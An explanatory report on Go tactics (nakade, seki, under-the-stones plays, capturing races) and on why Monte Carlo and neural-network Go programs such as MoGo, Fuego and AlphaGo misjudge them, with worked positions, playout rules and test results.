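# Tactical patterns that computer Go programs misjudge: capturing races, nakade, plays under the stones and related shapes

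## What must one know about Go and Go programs first?

Go is a board game that began in China more than two thousand years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. For decades, the methods that had made computers strong at chess worked poorly in Go. Programs then improved in two jumps, one from about 2006 and another from 2016, and the best now play far better than any human. Yet at every stage they have misjudged certain local fights that a competent human player reads correctly. To understand these errors, a reader needs to know the rules, a few Go terms, and roughly how the programs choose a move.

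### Stones, liberties and capture

Positions below use a letter for the column, counted from the left, and a number for the row, counted from the bottom, so A1 is the lower left corner.

Once placed, a stone stays on its point unless the opponent captures it. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. (Nihon Ki-in's *Capture stones by surrounding them*, a beginners' lesson from the Japanese Go association, calls them breathing spaces.) A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three at the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain is captured and comes off the board.

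If White has a stone on C3 and Black has stones on B3, C2 and C4, the white stone has one liberty left, D3, and is in atari. Black captures it by playing D3. Most rule sets forbid suicide, which means filling the last liberty of one's own chain without capturing anything. But captured enemy stones are removed first, so a move onto a completely surrounded point is legal if it captures something.

The ko rule stops players from capturing back and forth forever. Suppose Black has stones on B3, C2 and C4, and White has stones on C3, D2, D4 and E3. Black captures the C3 stone by playing D3. The new black stone has a single liberty, C3, and without the ko rule White could capture it at once by playing there, which would restore the earlier position. The rule forbids this immediate recapture, so White must first play somewhere else, ideally with a threat that Black has to answer. Many rule sets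 also ban any move that repeats any earlier position of the whole board.

The game ends when both players pass. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, most programs use a form of the Chinese scoring rules, in which each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points they enclose. White adds a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second.

In this report, a chain is a set of connected stones of one color, which are captured together. Some writers on computer Go use "group" to mean a single chain, and others use it to mean several chains that live or die together. This report uses the second meaning, but a group can also be one chain that lives or dies on its own.

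### Eyes, and three points in a row

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. Suppose Black has stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1, and White has stones on every point around them. Black has two liberties left, A1 and C1, and each is an eye. White cannot play on either point, because the white stone would have no liberty while Black still had the other eye. White would need to play both points at once, so Black can lose the group only by filling one of its eyes. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill its outside liberties and then legally capture it by playing in the eye, its last liberty.

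Without the stone on B1, Black encloses three empty points in a row, A1, B1 and C1. Whether the group lives depends on who plays the middle point. If Black plays B1, the group has two eyes again and is alive.

If White plays B1, the group is dead, although it takes a few more moves to show why. White adds a second stone at A1. C1 is now the last liberty for both the two white stones and the black group, so Black has to capture by playing there. This leaves A1 and B1 empty. White plays B1 again, and Black's only liberty is A1. If Black captures the white stone by playing A1, the group has only B1 left, and White plays there and captures everything. Experienced players never play out this sequence, but leave the dead group on the board and remove it when the game is over.

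White's first move, at B1, is a nakade, a play inside a single enclosed space that stops the surrounding group from making two eyes. The word also names the resulting dead shape. White's second move, at A1, is a self-atari, a move that leaves one's own stones with a single liberty. Self-atari is usually a blunder, but here it is how White kills the group, which is one reason the random games inside Monte Carlo programs handled nakade badly.

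Only certain spaces can be killed this way, and strong players know them by heart. Richard Hunter, in *The Basics of Nakade* (2000), goes through them by size:

- **Three points.** Both possible shapes, straight and bent, go to whoever plays the middle.
- **Four points.** A square is dead as it stands. A "pyramid", three in a row with a fourth point attached to the middle one, depends on who moves first. The other three shapes are alive.
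- **Five points.** Two shapes depend on who moves first: a square with one extra point, known as the bulky five, and a cross. The rest are alive.
- **Six points.** One shape depends on who moves first, a cross with one of its corners filled in. (The edge of the board adds exceptions: a two-by-three rectangle is safe in the open and can die in the corner.)

Often the attacker already has stones inside the space. The group's status then depends on whether the attacker can fill all but one point of the space with a shape that leaves a killable space when captured. A group around four black stones in a pyramid is dead, but if the four stones form a zigzag, which Hunter calls a dogleg, capturing them leaves a living space. In his next article in the British Go Journal (2000), Hunter adds that a well-placed move by the defender can force the attacker into a harmless shape instead of a killing one.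 The status of such a group can therefore depend on a single point, and counting its empty points is not enough to determine it.

### Races, standoffs and sacrifices

A semeai, or capturing race, is a fight between two groups in which each must capture the other to live. For example, suppose a black chain on D1, D2 and D3 stands beside a white chain on E1, E2 and E3. Safe enemy stones enclose each chain, so Black's only liberties are C1, C2 and C3, and White's are F1, F2 and F3. Each chain has three liberties and no room for two eyes, so whoever moves first wins. With four liberties against three, the side with four wins even if it moves second, so a good player will not add a move there.

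Real races are harder to count, partly because of approach moves. An approach move is a preparatory move that a player needs before filling a liberty without self-atari. Suppose White has a chain on D2, E2, F2 and E1, with safe black stones on C2, D3, E3, F3 and G2. The chain has two liberties, D1 and F1. If Black plays D1 at once, that stone has a single liberty at C1, and White captures it by playing there. Black therefore needs three moves to capture the chain: C1, D1 and then F1. The last liberty never needs an approach move, because filling it captures the chain. A player or program that counts only liberties will be wrong by one move in such a race, and races are usually decided by a single move.

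Some races have no winner because they end in seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones. For example, suppose Black has a chain on C1, C2, C3 and D3, White has a chain on E1, E2 and E3, and safe enemy stones surround each chain so that the only liberties of either are the two points between them, D1 and D2. If Black plays D1, both chains have only D2 left, and White captures by playing there. Likewise, if White plays first, Black captures. Both players should therefore leave D1 and D2 empty until the end of the game, and both chains live without two eyes.

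Ishi-no-shita, "under the stones", is the strangest of these patterns. A player lets the opponent capture some stones in order to play on the points they leave empty. Here is a small case:

- Black has four stones in a square on B1, B2, C1 and C2, and safe stones on D3, E1 and E2.
- White has a chain on A1, A2, A3, B3 and C3, and a single stone on D2.

The black square has one liberty, D1. White plays there, captures all four stones and seems to have gained an eye. But the white stones on D1 and D2 do not connect to the rest, and Black puts them in atari by playing C2, where one of the captured stones had been. If White extends to C1, Black captures three stones from B1; if White plays B2, Black captures two from C1, and White loses the eye in both cases. Hunter returned to the idea in the British Go Journal (2002) and pointed out that a square makes good bait because the space it leaves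 has no key point, so capturing it does not threaten to make two eyes, and the other side is free to cut. According to Go4Go's *The Under the Stones tesuji (1)*, the pattern belongs mostly to composed problems but occasionally appears in games, even professional ones.

The last term is the ladder, a chase by repeated atari. Black stones on C4, D3, E3 and D5 hold a white stone on D4 in atari. White runs to E4 and has two liberties. Black takes one with F4, White turns to E5, Black plays E6, White turns to F5, and so on in a staircase towards the opposite corner. At the edge of the board White runs out of room and loses the whole chain. If a white stone already stands in the path, even on the far side of the board, the chain connects to it and escapes, and Black is left with a trail of weak stones. Every move in a ladder is forced, so a beginner can follow one for thirty moves.

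### Handicaps and ranks

When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places extra stones, called handicap stones, before play starts. Nine is the most in regular use. On the amateur scale described in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010), a weak player might be 20 kyu. The number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves, then rises from 1 dan to 7 dan. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, and the scale has no zero, so a 3 dan gives a 2 kyu four stones. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which starts roughly where the amateur one stops and has much smaller steps.

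The handicaps programs needed to beat humans roughly trace the history of computer Go. In the 1990s, the winner of the yearly Ing Cup for programs played young humans, often trainee professionals. Couëtoux and colleagues record that Goliath won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991 and Handtalk with 11 stones in 1997, but no program had won with nine by the last Ing Cup in 2000. MoGo, a program of the next generation, beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones in 2008.

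### Three kinds of program

Until about 2006, Go programs relied on hand-written knowledge. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) surveys the designs. An influence function estimated who owned the empty points by giving each stone a value that spread outwards and faded with distance. A library of patterns suggested moves. Small, fast searches handled local questions, such as whether a ladder works or a group can make two eyes. These programs had explicit code for most of the terms above but were still weak.

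Go programs had trouble with the whole board. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula, and even counting the pieces gives a usable score. Nobody found a formula for Go that was both fast and sensible. The search is also much bigger in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves a turn, against 37 in chess, and about 300 turns a game, against 57.

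Monte Carlo programs, which dominated from about 2006 to 2015, dropped the formula. To judge a position, such a program finishes the game many times with fast, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. Each of these quick games is called a playout. Bernd Bruegmann's earlier program, Gobble, used playouts alone and was much weaker than its hand-written rivals. Combining playouts with a search tree, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), made the later programs stronger.

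### One cycle of the search

The tree starts with the current position and grows by repeating four steps, thousands of times or more, until time runs out.

1. **Descent.** From the current position the program follows the highest-scoring move, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it leaves the part of the tree built so far.
2. **Playout.** From there it plays both sides to the end of the game with a fixed, fast rule, and scores the final board.
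3. **Update.** It adds one visit to every position it passed through in the tree, and a win for the side that won.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position to the tree.

When time is up, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.

The score in the first step has to settle a conflict. A move with good results so far deserves more attention, but a move with bad results may only have been unlucky. The classic answer is the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

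score(m) = W(m) / n(m) + C × √( log N / n(m) )

Here n(m) is the number of times the program has tried move m from this position, W(m) is how many of those tries ended in a win, and N is the number of simulations through the position. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus, weighted by the constant C, that shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

Suppose a position has had 100 simulations and C is 1. One move has won 48 of 80, a rate of 0.60, and gets a bonus of 0.24. Another has won 9 of 20, a rate of 0.45, and gets a bonus of 0.48. The totals are 0.84 and 0.93, so the program tries the second move next, despite its lower win rate.

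With a large enough C, this procedure is mathematically guaranteed to settle on the best move if given unlimited simulations, but Gelly and colleagues note that this may take a very long time. They expect the method to work best when shallow estimates already resemble deep ones, that is, when the average playout is a fair guide to the true result. In the fights described above, the average playout is often no guide at all, because the result depends on one exact sequence that random moves seldom find.

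This makes the program depend heavily on the playout rule. Couëtoux and colleagues call the bandit part (the UCB score and its relatives) inessential to success in a large game, and consider the playout rule and the Go knowledge in the tree much more important. Strong programs used playouts that were only partly random. In the scheme Rimmel and colleagues describe, a playout first tries to save stones that the last move put in atari, then looks for a familiar pattern next to that move, and picks a random point only if it finds none. Rules like these make the average playout more realistic, but they also determine in advance which moves will almost never occur in one.

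### What neural programs changed

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and nearly every strong program since has followed its general design. These programs still use tree search, but they now use neural networks for two jobs within it. A neural network is a large adjustable function that a computer fits to examples.

The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, roughly how likely the move is to be worth searching. The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning. This estimate replaces the playout, so the program can evaluate a new position without finishing the game. The first AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the playout's result. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no playouts.

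The score in the descent changes as well. A common form is

score(m) = Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N / ( 1 + n(m) )

where Q(m) is the average value found below move m, P(m) is the probability from the policy network, and c is again a constant. The bonus still fades as a move collects tries, but it now starts in proportion to P(m). If the policy network gives the one winning move a tiny probability, the search may spend its whole budget elsewhere. That budget is the number of visits, the count of positions the program examines before it moves.

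The first AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero used self-play only, and this became the usual method. The program starts with random networks and uses search to choose its moves in games against itself. For each position it stores how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who won the game. Training then adjusts the policy network towards those visit counts and the value network towards those results. The program plays the next batch of games with the improved networks, and this repeats over millions of games.

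Programmers give the networks no rules about liberties or eyes beyond what the rules of Go require, though some later programs do supply a few such facts as input. The networks learn about capturing races from the ones that come up in self-play. They learn little about positions that hardly ever arise when the program plays itself, and groups that close into a ring around other stones turned out to be among these.

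### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a recurring kind of position that a program misjudges although it plays well overall. A generally weak player makes errors in all kinds of positions. For example, an amateur 1 dan loses to a 5 dan through many small misjudgements, and four handicap stones make the game fair. A handicap can't measure the weakness of a program that plays like a 5 dan for two hundred moves and then treats a dead group as alive. The program's rank is an average over ordinary games, in which such a position may hardly ever arise, so the rank can stay high despite the error. An opponent who knows about the error can steer the game towards such a position and beat a program that would otherwise be far too strong.

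More playouts reduce the chance errors in a Monte Carlo program, because lucky and unlucky results cancel, but they do not reduce errors built into the playout rule, which bias every playout in the same direction. Running ten times as many playouts then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value, and the program improves only once the search tree is deep enough to contain the right sequence. A value network that misjudges a whole class of positions causes the same problem, because the search must reach positions outside that class before it can correct the estimate.

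The term "misjudge" fits best when competent players read a position easily, the program fails on many variants of it, and the failures mostly err in the same direction. The boundary is not sharp, but a problem that also defeats strong humans is simply hard, and a single misread ladder may be an accident. A program can also give a badly wrong chance of winning and still play the right move, because the alternatives look worse. The error affects the game only when it changes a move, for example when the program leaves a group undefended because the group already seems safe.

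## Why did Monte Carlo programs take dead groups for living ones?

The nakade error is the best-documented playout fault that led a program to leave a dying group undefended. Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues (2009), in *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, called it a known weakness of their own program, MoGo, and of many programs built the same way. A group that is dead by nakade survives in a large share of the playouts, so the estimate shows no danger and the program plays elsewhere.

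### How the group survives

Take the black group from the first section that encloses three points in a row, A1, B1 and C1, with B1 as the key point. Now suppose that a playout picks points at random. At some stage one side plays the first stone inside the space, and there are six ways for this to happen:

- Black plays B1 and has two eyes.
- Black plays A1 or C1. Two neighbouring points remain, which make only one eye, and the group dies.
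- White plays B1, and the group dies.
- White plays A1 or C1. This stone has one liberty, B1. Black captures it by playing there, which also gives Black the middle point and two eyes.

Black lives in three of the six cases, so random playouts give the group a roughly even chance of living. With correct play, whether it lives depends only on who moves next.

Extra Go knowledge can make this worse. Suppose White has played B1 and filled all the outside liberties. The white stone and the black group now share their last two liberties, A1 and C1. As the first section showed, White can finish the kill only with a self-atari at one of these points. Black can't play at either point without putting the whole group in atari. If the playout rule forbids self-atari to both sides, both pass, and every playout that reaches this position wrongly counts Black's dead group as alive, as it would in a seki.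 Rimmel and colleagues list avoiding big self-ataris among the classical playout rules, and add that nakade complicates this rule.

Some programmers therefore blamed the knowledge in the playouts more than the randomness. Purely random playouts occasionally hit the killing point, but the rules added to make playouts more sensible almost always select another move.

The search tree doesn't correct the playouts here, because it picks moves by their results, and White's move at B1 barely changes the average result until several more moves have followed it inside the space. According to Rimmel and colleagues, no player wants to play there because the evaluation stays the same unless many moves go into the nakade. So the search gives these moves few visits. If each of four moves in the killing line received one visit in twenty, only one simulation in 160,000 would follow the line through all four.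 As a result, the program doesn't defend in time when its own group is in danger.

### MoGo's playouts and the three-point rule

In the version that Chaslot and colleagues set out to repair, MoGo chose each playout move by going down a short list:

1. If the last move was an atari, save the threatened stones if possible.
2. Otherwise, look at the eight points around the last move. If any of them is empty and fits a hand-made pattern of three points by three, play one of these at random.
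3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
4. Otherwise, play any legal move at random.
5. If there is no legal move, pass.

No step on the list deals with the size or shape of an eye space.

MoGo lost a game because of this fault. Playing White, it had a group around F1 that needed one more move to live, and it played H4. Black killed the group by replying at J4, the next point to the right (Go notation omits the letter I). MoGo should have played J4 itself. Chaslot and colleagues also give three similar positions in which MoGo, as Black, didn't recognise that its group was dead.

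The repair adds a step after the first one, in which MoGo checks the empty points directly beside the last move. If one of them belongs to a hole of exactly three connected points, enclosed by enemy stones or the edge of the board, MoGo plays the centre of the hole. The check takes little computation because three connected points form either a straight line or a bend, and both have an obvious middle.

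With this rule, a defender in a playout who completes a three-point space without securing two eyes loses the group on the next move. Playouts after a bad defence now mostly end with a dead group and those after a good one with a living group, so the search can act on the difference. In the position from the lost game, the repaired MoGo chose J4, and it also got the other three positions right.

However, the rule makes the attacker play in the centre of an enemy hole without making the defender play in the centre of its own. The playouts may therefore underestimate a group's chance of living when its owner is about to move. This does little harm near the top of the tree, where the search tries the defender's moves one by one, but it could matter further down.

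Chaslot and colleagues considered going beyond three points and coding a large set of known nakade shapes, but gave two reasons against it. Playouts have to be very fast, and abrupt changes to them often had disappointing effects. A playout rule that plays much better Go on its own can produce a much worse program when used inside the tree search. Rimmel and colleagues explain that balance between the two sides matters more than strength, since the average result stays useful if both sides err equally. Knowledge of eye shapes easily upsets this balance. The programmer of Valkyria, another Monte Carlo program, found that a mistake in the balance could make a program start hopeless invasions, or defend against invasions that it could simply have killed. The program won less often, but no single move was bad enough to debug.

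### Testing new MoGo against old

Chaslot and colleagues then played the repaired MoGo against the old version. The repaired version should win half the games if the rule made no difference.

| Board | Thinking allowed per move | Games won by new MoGo |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 10,000 simulations | 52.8% ± 0.5 |
| 9×9 | 100,000 simulations | 55.6% ± 0.6 |
| 9×9 | 300,000 simulations | 56.2% ± 0.9 |
| 9×9 | 5 seconds, 8 cores | 55.8% ± 1.4 |
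| 9×9 | 15 seconds, 8 cores | 60.5% ± 1.9 |
| 9×9 | 45 seconds, 8 cores | 66.2% ± 1.4 |
| 19×19 | 100,000 simulations | 53.2% ± 1.1 |

The gain grew with thinking time. Most of the evidence for this comes from the timed games, since the change in the gain from 100,000 to 300,000 simulations is within the margin of error. The timed games are also the fairer test, because the time the new version spends on its extra rule counts towards its time limit.

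Chaslot and colleagues report the trend without really explaining it, but the difference between the two versions suggests a likely explanation. With little time, both versions make many errors of every kind, and these decide most games. More time removes many of the chance errors but few of those built into the playout rule, so old MoGo's nakade error decides a larger share of the games. Even at 45 seconds a move on eight cores, old MoGo's tree did not grow deep enough to find the killing moves and close the gap.

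The result on the full board is modest by comparison. At the same 100,000 simulations, a program with a different change from the same article won 73.7% of its games on 19×19. That change sent some playout moves into large empty areas to make the playouts more varied, and involved no tactics. On 9×9 the two changes were about equally useful. A programmer who wanted a stronger program on the full board had good reason to work on variety first.

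These percentages also measure only how often the fault decides a game between two near-copies of one program, neither of which tries to exploit it. They don't show how much the fault weakens the program against an opponent who does. Chaslot and colleagues remark that, because they developed MoGo mainly through self-play, the weakness almost never appeared until humans found it.

### What the rule misses

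The three-point rule does not apply to holes of four, five or six points, although several such shapes can be killed. It can apply after a capture, but only if the capture leaves a hole of exactly three points.

Larger spaces are also harder because the attacker often has to build the killing shape one stone at a time. In an example Hunter gives in the British Go Journal, White has a seven-point space with two black stones inside. Black can kill by adding four stones to make the six-point killing shape, but at every step the stones in place must also form a killing shape, or White can capture them and live. One misplaced stone produces a zigzag that doesn't kill, and Black can't correct the mistake. If White moves first, White can force that outcome and live in seki. A random playout is unlikely to add the four stones in a suitable order, and MoGo's rule doesn't help with any of them.

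MoGo also lost a game in which the defender did capture something. Chaslot and colleagues present it as a more complicated nakade that their rule doesn't solve, and say they have no general tool for the problem. Rimmel and colleagues explain that White can capture the black stones inside the group but can't make two eyes afterwards, so the group is dead.

Playouts are particularly unreliable in this position. Capturing several stones usually rescues a group, and MoGo's playouts readily make captures. Here, though, the attacker can still kill the group by playing next on one of the points just emptied. A random playout usually puts that move somewhere else, which gives the defender time to make two eyes.

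### Playing under the stones

Ishi-no-shita also involves playing on points where one's own stones have just been captured. Writers disagree about how much the term covers. Matthews (2000), in *On Your Side*, includes snapbacks, in which a player gives up a stone and immediately captures the stones that took it. In the forum thread *under the stones*, dohduhdah quoted a similarly broad definition, and the Go writer John Fairbairn objected. According to Fairbairn, the term in Japanese reference works means a resource with an element of surprise, which excludes simple kos, snapbacks and standard nakade shapes. An unusual nakade, such as one of thirty stones, can qualify. The traditional kind of ishi-no-shita is a cut, and an older Japanese name for it was *atogiri*, or "after-cut".

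A full example of the cut can be built from the small one in the first section:

- Black has the same square of four stones on B1, B2, C1 and C2, and a main group on D3, E1, E2, E3, F2 and G2.
- White has a stone on D2, and safe stones all around on A1, A2, A3, B3, C3, D4, E4, F4, G3, H1 and H2.

White has just played D2, which puts the square in atari. It is Black's turn, and the main group has to make two eyes.

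The natural move, D1, loses all the black stones. It captures the stone on D2, rescues the square and makes an eye, but White then plays G1, which takes away the only other place for an eye.

**Sacrifice.** Black plays G1 instead. This makes an eye at F1 and abandons the square.

White plays D1 and captures four stones. White now occupies D1 and D2, where Black's second eye would have been. The main group has two liberties left, its eye at F1 and an outside point at F3.

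Black plays C2, where one of the captured stones had been. This cuts off the white stones on D1 and D2 from C3 and leaves them with one liberty, at C1. As in the smaller example, White can't save them, and capturing them gives Black a second eye around D1 and D2. White can still attack the black stones on the left, but Black has time to answer and connect them.

Black has to cut at C2 immediately. If Black plays C1 first, White connects at C2 and the main group is dead. Go4Go shows a second standard form, in which Black adds a stone to make a zigzag of four, lets White capture all four, and recaptures to form the second eye.

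After White's capture, a random playout with 60 empty points has only a 1 in 60 chance of playing C2 immediately. MoGo would probably play it more often, because C2 is diagonally next to White's last move and MoGo's patterns cover such points. Its nakade rule would not help, since the capture opens up four points and the rule applies only to three. If the position is already on the board, a decent search would probably find C2, because it is only the third move of the sequence. The risk is greater when the sacrifice lies ten moves ahead, beyond the part of the tree that the program has searched well, because the evaluation then depends on the playouts alone.

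This account of the cut is inferred from how playouts work. The recorded failures are the lost game with H4 and J4, the three similar positions, and the game in which the captured stones didn't save the group. The last is the only published case found of a Monte Carlo program misjudging a play on points where stones had just been captured. It may not count as ishi-no-shita by Fairbairn's narrower definition, because the published explanation describes a nakade and mentions no cut.

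A program's failure to see the cut would also be harder to call a blind spot, because strong humans miss it too. Matthews recalls a game from the 1995 Meijin title match in Japan, in which the champion Kobayashi Koichi overlooked an under-the-stones capture and so miscounted the threats in a ko fight. Mike Novack, a contributor to the forum thread, argued that the pattern seldom appears on the board because weaker players don't see it and, when both players are strong enough to see it, they avoid it. Another contributor replied that it isn't very rare in professional games. By contrast, any reasonably experienced player knows the three-point shapes of ordinary nakade by heart, so MoGo's errors on them are much stronger evidence of a blind spot.

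### What other programs did

Fuego, a program that beat a top professional on the small board in 2009, had an even simpler remedy. According to Rimmel and colleagues, when a playout was about to play a single stone into self-atari, Fuego moved the stone to the adjacent point instead. In the row of three, this turns White's bad moves at A1 and C1 into the killing move at B1. Five of the six possible first moves inside the space now kill the group, up from three.

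The trick also works in some larger shapes. In the four-point pyramid and the five-point cross, each tip touches only the centre, so a stone that starts on a tip ends up on the key point. In the bulky five, the trick works from the one point that sticks out, but not from the far corners of the square, where a stone has two liberties and isn't in self-atari. Unlike MoGo's rule, the trick doesn't require a hole of an exact size, but it does nothing until a playout chooses a point inside the space. Because it applies only to single stones, it doesn't help the attacker add the second or third stone to a killing shape.

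In Valkyria's playouts, the attacker played the vital point right after the defender captured a nakade shape. MoGo's unsolved game required this kind of move. But Valkyria encoded only how to play in the space after a capture, not which shapes make one eye and which make two, so it could treat a group as unsettled when the group was already alive or dead. Valkyria's built-in Go knowledge made it at least ten times slower than Leela, a rival program, on the same hardware.

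Before MoGo came to dominate, Valkyria could often win games it should have lost by exploiting other programs' weakness in life and death. Its programmer still thought that the rival programmers were right to accept this weakness. On this view, if a program wins the fight over eye space nine times out of ten, it hardly matters that it usually goes wrong in the tenth game, where the group's life remains unsettled. This is a good argument about average results, but it is weaker against an opponent who can bring about the tenth case every time. The 66.2% in MoGo's longest games also suggests that the disadvantage wasn't small even without such an opponent.

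By 2016, nakade knowledge had become one ingredient among many. AlphaGo's playout policy included 8,192 nakade patterns, next to more than 100,000 patterns of other kinds. It used them differently from MoGo. MoGo's rule was absolute: if the hole was there, it played the centre. Silver (2016) describes a policy in which each pattern has a weight, and the patterns that a move fits combine to set its probability:

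P(m) ∝ exp( w₁f₁(m) + w₂f₂(m) + … )

Each f is 1 if move m fits its pattern and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight of that pattern. DeepMind fitted the weights to 8 million positions from human games. A nakade pattern could make the killing move more likely without forcing it, and how much more likely depended on how often humans had played such moves.

Exactly when a pattern counted as a match is less clear. AlphaGo's feature list describes a move that fits a nakade pattern "at captured stone", which suggests a reply on points just emptied by a capture, much as in Valkyria. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), however, the program scans every point on the board and checks whether a move there captures something and whether it fits one of the patterns.

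DeepMind didn't rely on these patterns to solve the problem. Silver notes that AlphaGo's playouts contained less handcrafted knowledge than those of the best earlier programs, that evaluation by playouts is "frequently inaccurate", and that AlphaGo addressed this with its value network. The playouts still mattered a good deal, since AlphaGo's rating in DeepMind's tests was 2,890 with both playouts and value network, 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without the playouts. DeepMind switched the playouts on or off as a whole, so these tests don't show how much the nakade patterns contributed.

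## Why did Monte Carlo programs misjudge capturing races?

Chaslot and colleagues listed semeai (capturing races) with nakade among the situations that better move selection in the search tree had not solved. Programs misjudge both because their playouts reach the wrong result on average, but races are harder to fix. A short rule can often find the killing move in a nakade because only one or two points matter, while judging a race requires comparing the two sides' liberties, which playouts don't count.

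### How a person solves a race

People seldom read a long race move by move. According to Nakamura's *Counting liberties in Go capturing races* (2009), experts count the liberties in each part of the fight and add them up.

*Conditional combinatorial games and their application to analyzing capturing races in Go* (Müller, 2003) sorts these liberties by type. An outside liberty touches only one of the two groups, a shared liberty touches both, and the rest lie inside eyes. An outside liberty is "plain" if the opponent can fill it without preparation. If the opponent must play approach moves first, those moves are added to the count. The count can also be lower than the number of liberties. In an example from the tutorial *capturing races*, a group with seven liberties is captured in six moves because one of the attacker's moves is an atari that the defender has to answer.

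A few rules then give the winner. Let a be the number of liberties that only the attacker has, d the number that only the defender has, and s the number they share. Eye liberties count towards a and d. If the attacker moves first, it captures the defender in these cases:

- **Neither group has an eye:** a − d is at least s − 1, or at least 0 if they share no liberties.
- **The defender has an eye at least as large as any the attacker has:** a − d is at least s.
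- **Only the attacker has an eye, or it has the larger one:** a + s is at least d.

Eyes of one, two and three points count as equally large. Nakamura credits the first two rules to Müller, and the third comes from *capturing races*. The opponent can fill an eye's last point only at the end, so an attacker without an eye must first fill all the shared liberties, which are also the attacker's own liberties.

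antti (2021), in *Semeai 101*, works through a typical race without eyes. White has four outside liberties, Black has two, and they share three. If White moves first, a − d is 2 and s − 1 is also 2, so White captures Black. If Black moves first, White is one move short and the result is a seki. The order of moves matters too. White has to fill Black's outside liberties first. If White starts with the shared ones, each move also removes a white liberty, and Black captures White instead.

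### Large eyes

Large eyes are where simple counting goes most wrong. Müller gives the number of moves it takes to fill an eye that the opponent can keep from becoming two:

| Points in the eye | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 |

An eye of n points, with n at least 3, provides (n² − 3n)/2 + 3 liberties, minus one for each enemy stone already inside.

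Large eyes take extra moves to fill because the defender captures the attacker's stones along the way. To attack a five-point eye, the attacker places four stones in it. The defender captures them with one move, leaving a four-point eye that the attacker has to start filling again. The four-point eye takes 5 moves, so the five-point eye takes 5 + (4 − 1) = 8.

In the following race, counting a five-point eye as five gives the wrong winner. Black's group encloses a cross of five points, with a white stone on the centre, and has no other liberties. White's group has six plain outside liberties and no eye. The groups share no liberties. If the eye counts as five, White needs only four more moves and Black needs six, so White seems to be winning easily. In fact White needs 8 − 1 = 7 moves and loses even when moving first:

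1. White adds three stones to the cross. Black fills two white liberties, then captures all four stones.
2. White plays the centre of the remaining four points and adds two more stones. Black fills two more liberties, then captures the three stones.
3. White plays the middle of the last three points, and Black fills White's fifth liberty.
4. White still needs two moves. Black needs one and captures White first.

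Müller analyses a harder problem of the same kind. Black has three outside liberties and a five-point eye containing one white stone. The eye takes seven more moves to fill, so White needs ten moves to capture Black. White has eight plain liberties, two non-plain liberties, and room to make an eye. White can win if it moves first, but not if it uses that move to make the eye. In other races, where the two sides share liberties and Black has no large eye, making an eye would be the only good move.

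Müller divides capturing races (semeai) into nine classes. In classes 0 to 2, a program can find the result by counting, without search. The simplest of these have one chain on each side that must be saved, only plain outside and shared liberties, and at most one eye per side. The other classes include races that need search and unclear fights that may still become races. In *Race to Capture*, Müller successfully tested an algorithm for the basic classes against the top programs of 1999. The Monte Carlo programs that later took over instead judged a race by playing it out at random.

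### What random play does to a count

In a playout, Black and White alternate, but many of their moves land elsewhere on the board, so a player may fill two enemy liberties before the opponent fills any. Suppose that each move in the race is equally likely to be Black's or White's, and that one side needs three more moves to capture while the other needs four.

With correct play, the side that needs three moves always wins. In the random version, the race ends after at most six moves, and this side wins if it makes at least three of the six. Of the 64 equally likely sequences, 20 give it exactly three moves, 15 four, 6 five and 1 all six, so it wins in 42 of the 64, or 66%.

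The error grows with the length of the race. In a race of ten moves against eleven, the side that is ahead always wins with correct play, but wins only 59% of the time with random play. This fits the report by Rimmel and colleagues that playouts may give each player about a 50% chance in a race that one of them has clearly won.

More playouts only measure the 66% more precisely, and Browne (2011) published a simple counterexample to the idea that they necessarily give better estimates.

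The error also affects the program's choice of moves. If the side that is ahead adds a move to the race, it needs two more moves against the opponent's four, and its winning rate in the illustration rises from 66% to 81%. The program can therefore waste a turn on a race it has already won. Without that extra move, the losing side wins 34% of the playouts, so its program overestimates its position and may keep adding stones to a lost fight or play too safely elsewhere.

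Random play can go wrong in more ways in real races. In the approach-move example from the first section, Black has to play C1 before D1, and a playout that reverses them loses a stone. Playouts can also fill shared liberties too early or fail to retake the key point of an eye after a capture. Some races are also very long. Nakamura gives a composed problem, hard enough to stump high-dan professionals, in which Black settles the race with move 11 but needs 49 moves to capture the stones. A person can stop at move 11 and count, but a playout has to play the other 38 moves.

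Playouts in strong programs tended to answer close to the last move, so the two sides took turns more often in a race. Graf, Schaefers and Platzner note in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go* that adding more local attack and defence helped in some kinds of race, though such rules can also upset the balance between the two sides.

### Why the search tree does not fix the count

Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, explains the problem from experience with Pachi, one of the strongest open-source programs of the time. The solution to a race is usually one exact sequence, and any departure from it can be disastrous, so the results may not improve gradually as the search approaches the solution. Tree search normally relies on that gradual improvement to find good moves.

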